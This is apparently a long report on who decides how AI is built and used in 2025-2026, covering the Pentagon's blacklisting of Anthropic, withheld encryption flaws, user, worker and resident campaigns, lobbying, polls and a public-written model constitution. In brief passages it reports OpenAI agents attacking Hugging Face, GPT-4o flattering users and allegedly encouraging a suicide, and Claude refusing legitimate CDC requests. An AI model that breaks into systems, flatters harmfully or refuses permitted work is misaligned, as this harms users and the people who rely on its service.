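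At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. Some agencies cut off Claude that day, and others, including the Treasury, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security, followed within about a week. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

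Unlike Grok's users, Anthropic could take its objection to court. It brought two cases, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

Judge Rita Lin heard the case in San Francisco and temporarily blocked the measures in March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The government appealed the order (Axios, *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling*, 2026).

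On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views, in breach of the First Amendment, and had punished the company without giving it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a military system. Uncontradicted evidence from Anthropic showed that it couldn't alter or shut down Claude once the model was running on the department's systems. The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after he signed it, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

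Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said an appeal was likely. The government won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's designation under the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

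Lin's ruling ended the government-wide ban, but the appeals court left Anthropic shut out of military contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they will probably agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

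One incident in Lin's order gives Katsas's worry some support. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody suspected sabotage, but an army can't wait for a supplier to fix a refusal during a battle. The department already reduces that risk by testing each model before using it.

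### Whether the firm or the state should set such limits

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a supplier selling a critical system and keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

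Drawing on Anthropic's knowledge of its own product, Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also said that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Software that can read and connect millions of people's records may let an agency lawfully do what used to be impractical. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit if the law hasn't been updated to address this.

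Hegseth's complaint about a corporate veto is much stronger when officers have to ask the supplier for permission during an operation than when the limits are fixed in advance. If a contract rules out autonomous weapons, the department can plan around the rule or buy another model. The department's under secretary Emil Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic suggested officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but the offer would have given its executives a say in individual operations.

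The number of suppliers also affects how much power one firm's refusal has. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Some ChatGPT users left in protest over the deal. Anthropic's refusal stopped the military from using Claude for the two purposes, but the military could still look for another model to do the job. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, the same refusal would have come close to setting national policy.

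The government can also misuse its buying power. If it is allowed to punish a supplier for refusing, other suppliers have good reason to comply, and their judgement stops being a check. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made this argument when it asked for the rehearing. Congress could settle the underlying question with a law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance by AI, which would bind the department whichever company it bought from. Until it does, a company's freedom to refuse is worth protecting, even though the public has no more control over Anthropic's conditions than over its products.

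### Mythos and the organisations that got it first

Anthropic was meanwhile deciding who could use its own strongest model, Mythos. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. About a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access, as did some forty other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic had briefed senior American officials beforehand and later extended access to government partners. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying Mythos around this time, less than two months after Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

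Anthropic wanted defenders to have Mythos before attackers had anything similar, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. That head start also helps people who never use Mythos. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, for example, Windows users get the fix too.

That benefit doesn't reach everyone. Repairing Windows doesn't fix the payment software a small bank wrote for itself, and the bank can't search that code with Mythos unless Anthropic gives it the access that a large bank on the list already has. Security companies on the list can also offer customers a service that smaller competitors can't match. Most of the launch partners are American, so a foreign hospital or ministry has to hope that someone else finds the flaws in the programs it depends on.

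An organisation that Anthropic leaves out can ask again, but it has no independent body to appeal to. OpenAI has a similar programme that gives vetted security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. Individuals can apply, which is fairer to small organisations, though OpenAI still sets the conditions.

Restrictions like these often loosen over time. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nearly nine months because it feared people would use it to produce large amounts of fake text, and then published it. Anthropic now sells the public Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards. The public still can't use the hacking abilities that made Mythos worth restricting, and Anthropic decides whether and when that will change.

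### The encryption flaws of December 2026

Anthropic announced the existence of a product, Mythos. In December 2026 the public learned that Anthropic and OpenAI had found something of much wider importance, but did not learn exactly what it was.

On 2 December three American cybersecurity bodies, including the NSA, disclosed that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

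Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The statement didn't name the affected algorithms or give a date for publishing more.

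Almost everyone who banks or sends messages online depends on encryption, so the decision to withhold the details may concern billions of people. The few who made it had weeks or months to think about it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that everyone else had a few days of rumours, during which cryptocurrencies plunged and an American official said people didn't need to hoard food.

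Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing a security flaw also informs attackers. Researchers normally tell whoever can repair the flaw before they tell the public, but they often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish anyway. A deadline is harder to set here because replacing encryption can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will be slower.

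In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for the government instead of the NSA. The NSA breaks other people's codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can gain from a flaw that stays secret. It also has a poor record, since in 2013 leaked documents led cryptographers to conclude that it had placed a weakness in a NIST-approved method for generating random numbers.

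In the same week, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some newer encryption, and outside cryptographers quickly judged it impractical. Outsiders can't check the secret findings this way, so people have to take the word of the two companies and the government that there is no immediate danger. Briefing an independent panel would be a good compromise, because it could check that claim without publishing the method.

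It is still unclear whether the NSA also tried to stop the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a halt and proposed rules for future research. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports of a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The joint statement didn't mention a pause, but it argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

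*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's effort to a secret regulatory regime. The comparison is fair if the reports are right. A regulator normally has to publish its rules, and companies can challenge them in court. If a company agrees to a private request, there is nothing to challenge, and outsiders who would have objected may never hear of it.

### Who could object, and who could overrule

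| Case | Who decided | How quickly | Whom it affected | Who could object | Whether anyone reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | An unnamed person at xAI | Within hours | Dozens of posters and their readers | Users, by complaining | xAI did, within about a day |
| Grok's searches, July 2025 | Possibly nobody | Unknown | People who asked for Grok's opinion | Users, by complaining | xAI did, within days |
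| Ban on Anthropic, 2026 | Trump and Hegseth | Just over an hour | Federal agencies, contractors and Anthropic | Anthropic, in court | One court did, another upheld part of it |
| Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic | At release | Everyone without access | Excluded organisations, by asking | Anthropic did in part, through Fable |
| Encryption flaws, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government | Before the public knew | Almost everyone online | Experts, with little information | Not by 8 December |

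The people affected had no say beforehand in any of these cases. Only the ban on Anthropic went before someone who could overrule it, because a government had made the decision. The First Amendment restricts what Trump and Hegseth can do to a critic, but it doesn't restrict what xAI puts in a prompt or whom Anthropic accepts as a customer. Even with the ban, the party with the right to sue was a company with billions of dollars at stake, and a Treasury employee who lost a useful tool that week had no comparable remedy.

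How quickly decision-makers backed down had little to do with how many people their decisions affected. Within about a day, xAI undid a change that had produced a few dozen strange replies, because reversing it was easy and leaving it in place was embarrassing. The decision about encryption has by far the widest reach but has changed the least, and it also has the best reasons for secrecy.

These are only the cases that became public. People noticed Grok's May prompt because Grok answered a question about baseball with a lecture on South Africa. An instruction to be slightly kinder to one political party would have been much harder to spot, as the writing experiments suggest, since few people noticed a slant they agreed with. Reporters also watch Musk and the Pentagon more closely than they watch a small company that changes what its customer-service bot will discuss. The cases therefore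 show that a few people can make such changes quickly, but not how often they do.

Researchers could find some of the missing cases by asking every major chatbot the same few hundred political questions each day and looking for sudden changes in the answers. This would probably have detected the change in Grok's answer from misinformation to birth rates. It wouldn't detect a company's quiet agreement to stop a line of research.

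## Cases in which users, workers and residents tried to change a firm's course

xAI had little reason to defend what it had done when users complained about Grok, but in August 2025 users got OpenAI to partly reverse a decision it had just made. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some people had grown attached to GPT-4o, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as complacent and people-pleasing. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

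### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. According to the company, their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone. The protest brought GPT-4o back for six months and probably had some effect on the newer models.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because only paying subscribers could choose it. If one user in twelve was paying, as in late 2026, about 1.2% of those who had the choice were using GPT-4o, which is still a small minority.

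The movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision to retire GPT-4o a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last. OpenAI retired it anyway. No competitor could sell GPT-4o to the users who wanted to keep it, because OpenAI had never released the model's weights. That was also true in August, when there were more of these users.

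OpenAI may have been wrong to give in even the first time, because a model that flatters people can be popular and still be bad for some of them. That same month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him.

### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Department of War on the evening of Friday 27 February 2026, hours after the department broke with Anthropic. The next day, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as on Friday, according to Sensor Tower estimates in ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775%.

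The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* reports that new downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that Saturday, while Claude's rose by 51% and overtook ChatGPT's in the United States for the first time. But Claude's downloads had already risen by 37% on Friday, and OpenAI didn't announce the deal until late that day. Anthropic's refusal seems to have attracted customers by itself, so some of Claude's new users may never have used ChatGPT.

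None of this measures lost revenue, because deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription. If a million people had permanently cancelled $20-a-month plans, OpenAI would have lost $240 million a year, a little over 1% of its annualised revenue of more than $20 billion. Growth would soon have made up for that loss. According to ContentGrip, ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily users on mobile phones after the backlash.

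OpenAI kept the agreement, but within days Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement, and it added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Users can't take sole credit for the new wording, because hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits.

The boycott's demands were not very clear either. QuitGPT, the campaign behind much of it, had started before the defence deal, partly over a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a committee supporting Trump. Changing the contract couldn't satisfy users who had left because of the donation.

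### Letters, resignations and dismissals

The best-known success by technology workers came at Google. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that promise.

Google's employees were less successful in 2024, when some of them held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. Far fewer employees took part than had signed the Maven letter, but Google also had much more money at stake. Maven was reportedly worth about $9 million to Google, and Nimbus was worth $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon together.

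In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI quickly backed down and released former employees from those promises. The demand to drop the rule was specific and required little of the company, and the rule was embarrassing to defend.

Resigning alone has rarely changed much, because a company can usually replace one person, however talented. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, left that same month, warning publicly that safety had come second to products, and then joined Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the defence agreement, which continued. The revolt that brought Altman back in 2023 worked because nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together.

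In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI said they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't say publicly what the information was.

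The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

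Both accounts could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the rule said, and whether OpenAI had overlooked similar conduct by others.

The researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluator like METR learns much of what it knows from employees, so if employees become more guarded, the public will learn less too.

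### Local opposition to data centres

In the United States, a company usually needs permission from local officials to build a data centre. Residents therefore have more power to stop a data centre than ChatGPT's users have to stop a model. In 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data centre project, and the new board cancelled it the next month. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had backed an Amazon data centre.

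It's harder to say how much opponents have stopped nationally. An early tally, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers roughly the two years to March 2025. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, classifies $18 billion of those projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. It counts a project as blocked if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition.

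One withdrawal, by the developer Tract in Arizona, accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion in projects counted as blocked. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project in the same area with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so the old one still counts as blocked. It also warns against blaming local opposition alone, because electricity supply and market conditions hold projects up too.

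More recent counts are much larger. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in three months. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) puts the second-quarter figures at 45 projects and $68 billion.

The climate company Relae counted 16 cancelled data center projects, worth $64 billion, in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Relae leaves out projects that were only delayed, so its count is not comparable with totals that include them. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16, seven by refusing permission and four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

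Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, counts 833 opposition groups in 49 states. Maine came within one House vote of banning new data centres statewide, and in August the Republican governor of Texas, a state known for welcoming business, announced a moratorium, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests over data centre measures. They approved 27 restrictive measures, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support for them, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Nine of the 40 results were purely advisory. These places aren't typical of the country, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people already object. But in a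 poll the month before, 71% of people in Ohio wanted a temporary ban on new data centres, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

Despite all this, Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that construction in the main American markets reached a record in the first half of 2026, and that only 1.4% of existing capacity was vacant. With so little spare capacity, a blocked project could still make computing scarcer and more expensive, even if the developer eventually built it elsewhere.

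### Whether data centres are the wrong target

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) support these campaigns but think they may suit the AI companies. Schneier and Sanders argue that companies can withstand losing many proposals and can overcome protest when a site matters to them. Opponents do best against early, speculative plans that might never have gone ahead. Officials in Saline township, Michigan, a community of 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, the township settled, and construction is going ahead.

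Schneier and Sanders say that arguments about water and noise distract people from the wealth and political influence AI companies are accumulating. They want campaigners to demand state regulation, taxes on AI computing and limits on money in politics.

One reply is that people may already be using planning meetings to argue about those larger issues. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), published two days before Schneier and Sanders's article, describes the local fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. A resident who joins a group to stop a data centre also meets neighbours and learns which officials make the decisions. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centres a main issue in his Senate campaign, called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won.

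That reply shows that local fights can affect who holds national office, but Schneier and Sanders are right that such fights don't give residents any say over AI models. A town can refuse OpenAI a site or attach conditions about electricity, but it can't decide how ChatGPT talks to teenagers. A planning veto also protects one place by sending the developer to another, which may be poorer or less organised.

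### A march and several lawsuits

People who live far from a proposed site can still demonstrate. A photograph with Daly's article shows protesters marching through central London on 21 November 2026 to call for better AI safety. Marchers can't refuse a permit or withhold a company's revenue, so any effect has to come through politicians who want their votes, and that usually takes longer than the few weeks since the march.

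State attorneys general can act more directly, and in 43 American states voters elect them. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and sometimes helped with suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

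California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), reports that the state considers the Hugging Face break-in a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If courts accept that argument, developers could become liable for how they test unreleased models, a process customers have no influence over.

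These suits give the public leverage that a boycott lacks, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents and change its conduct. But the officials who bring the suits choose which harms to pursue and whether to settle. A parent who wants a different remedy can bring a private suit or vote against the attorney general at the next election. The cases are too recent to count as successes or failures.

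### What the companies spent on politics

AI companies and their investors try to influence the same officials, partly through ordinary lobbying, which costs little by their standards. OpenAI reported spending about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Meta about $24 million. That year, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Others, including some academics and members of Congress, also opposed the bill, so the companies' opposition may not have been decisive.

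*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that committees funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms. About $170 million of this came from crypto, which leaves roughly $80 million from AI.

AI money went to political networks on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, the largest network, opposes state regulation of AI and got much of its funding from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safety rules and has had money from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost, and said afterwards that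 the spending had helped to draw attention to AI.

Candidates backed by AI super PACs did poorly in November. The committees' biggest general-election bet lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which was itself spending an AI company's money, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats took control of Congress, and Republicans lost many races in which AI committees had spent nothing, so the result had less to do with AI than it seems to.

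A committee's win rate is also a poor measure of influence. Fairshake, the main crypto network, backed winners in 86 of its 93 races, but White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that it had won only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. By White's count, the side backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by 4 November.

Politicians may still respond to money that never gets spent. Leading the Future had $34 million in hand a week before the election, and a legislator considering an AI bill will remember what happened to Bores. The threat of such spending could weaken a bill without changing any election result. But the midterms showed that companies can't simply buy the outcome once voters care about an issue, and local anger over data centres had made many of them care.

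### Which conditions went with success

| Attempt | What people wanted | Their leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | The model back | Subscriptions | Restored for six months |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | The model kept | A few subscriptions | Retired |
| ChatGPT boycott, 2026 | Several things, including an end to the defence deal | Rival products | Deal amended and kept |
| Maven, 2018 | An end to the contract | Scarce staff | Contract lapsed, but Google later dropped its weapons pledge |
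| Nimbus, 2024 | An end to the contract | A small group of staff | Contract kept, protesters dismissed |
| OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Continued outside monitoring | An appeal to oversight bodies | OpenAI defended the dismissals |
| Saline township | No data centre | A legal veto | Developers sued and are building |
| Local votes, November 2026 | Limits on data centres | Local law | Limits won in 40 of 41 contests |

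A clear demand seems to help. When people asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o or to release former employees from a promise, everyone could see whether it had done so. But the #keep4o campaigners' demand in February was just as clear, and they failed. The boycott was easy to join because people had a ready alternative, and it rewarded Anthropic for its refusal, but the defence agreement survived. Employees who were hard to replace had the most influence when many of them acted together.

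How much money a company stood to lose by giving in may explain more than any of these. OpenAI could restore an old model at modest cost, and Maven was a tiny contract for Google. Nimbus and the defence agreement were worth much more to the companies involved. If that pattern is general, the public has the most influence when a company has little at stake.

A legal veto is the main exception, because it can stop a company that badly wants to go ahead. But its strength depends on the official's ability to defend it in court, and a township of 3,000 people, unlike a state, can't easily afford years of litigation against developers with billions of dollars.

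A handful of well-publicised cases can't prove that any of these conditions caused success, especially when the cases differ in several ways at once. The Maven protest, for example, had more signatories than the Nimbus protest, opposed a less valuable contract and faced friendlier management. Local ballots would normally allow a better test, because researchers could compare towns that narrowly approved a limit with towns that narrowly rejected one. But in November 2026 every town except Harwood, North Dakota, voted the same way, which leaves little to compare.

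## What people ask for: surveys, and trials in which the public helped write a model's rules

The ballots of November 2026 were about data centres, not how a chatbot should behave or how quickly companies should build the next one. The main evidence of people's views on those questions comes from opinion polls and a few trials that AI companies have run or paid for.

### How much say people feel they have

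In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how much control they had over the use of AI in their lives. According to The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*, 57% said little or none, and 61% wanted more. The question was about daily life, so the answers don't show that 61% of Americans want to help decide how OpenAI trains its models. Someone might answer "none" because a search engine shows them AI summaries they never asked for, and be satisfied with an off switch.

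Most Americans also lack confidence in the institutions that could make decisions about AI for them. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to "regulate use of AI effectively", and 59% had little or none in companies to "develop and use AI responsibly" (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that Democrats had become more sceptical of the government than Republicans were. The most likely reason is that a Republican was back in the White House, so the question partly measures what people think of whoever holds office.

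Most Americans want stricter rules for AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October poll from a progressive group, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. Respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that distrust of big technology companies crosses party lines.

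These majorities are too large and consistent to be a fluke of one poll. But "more regulation" could mean an age limit, a licence for frontier models or a ban, and someone who supports regulation in general may oppose a rule that makes ChatGPT more expensive.

Wording can change the apparent answer a good deal. In a Harris poll for Harvard University, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Pew had asked whether people expected the government to succeed, while Harris asked what they wanted, and the word "bipartisan" removed the fear that the other party would be in charge. A lobbyist could still quote Pew's 67% as opposition to government involvement, and a campaigner could quote Harris's 74% as support for it. A person can consistently want a government agency and doubt the government's ability. If the same people had answered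 both questions, at least 41% (67 + 74 − 100) would have held both views. The polls were seven months apart and Harris surveyed only voters, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

Poll answers also depend on whether people have to choose between concerns. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and few had much confidence in either party to manage it (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). When another pollster asked voters which worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption over AI escaping human control (Foundation for American Innovation's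 *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, 2026).

"Human control" also doesn't specify which humans. If one chief executive had sole command of a perfectly obedient AI, that AI would be under human control. Young Americans in the same pollster's focus groups came closer to this concern when they worried that AI was moving power from workers to companies and employers.

### What 272 experts expected

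In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others said, and can revise their answers over several rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this three times in late 2025 with 272 experts from many countries and a list of 24 risks.

On average, the experts gave "power centralisation" an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further precautions, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 25%. With practical, affordable precautions, their estimate fell to 11%. They expected precautions to help more with reckless competition between developers, lowering the chance from about 17% to 7%. One participant explained that those who develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical fixes can't easily change this.

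All the experts also chose the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Each risk would have got 12.5% if everyone had chosen at random, so the experts showed real concern about power centralisation but were far from agreement.

The 18% covers catastrophes of very different scales, since a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "authoritarian lock-in" could each count as one. The category also combined concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who expected AI to make a few people much richer and everyone else much worse off could have given a high number without expecting anyone to seize power. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, which nobody has checked against real frequencies.

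The experts considered AI users extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. For most risks, they held developers and governments mainly responsible for prevention. That matches the public's wish for stricter rules, but the experts and the public may still disagree about what those rules should be.

### The first model trained on rules from the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, let members of the public write rules for a model. The two organizations used Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, in which a model compares possible answers against written principles and training then makes the better answers more likely. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

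A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not race. The organisers left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a trial whose invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements by others. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could add their own after voting 30 times. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

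The organisers kept 275 of the statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals they thought they couldn't implement through training. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" for the last reason, so it could not become a rule no matter how many people supported it.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the organisers estimated the share of each group that would agree, and multiplied the two shares:

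score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

A statement with 95% support in one group and 10% in the other scores only 0.095, even if the first group is nine times as large. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

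Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and language, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test of social stereotypes. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

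These differences fit the public's rules, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed them. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Almost anyone can agree in principle that a model should be as helpful as possible and avoid all harm, but the public's influence would matter most when the model can't do both.

Anthropic hadn't promised to use the rules in its products. In March 2024 it announced that it had added one principle from the trial, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Roughly half of the public's 95 ideas were already in the constitution, so this was one of forty or fifty new ones. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

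### OpenAI's grants and its survey of model behaviour

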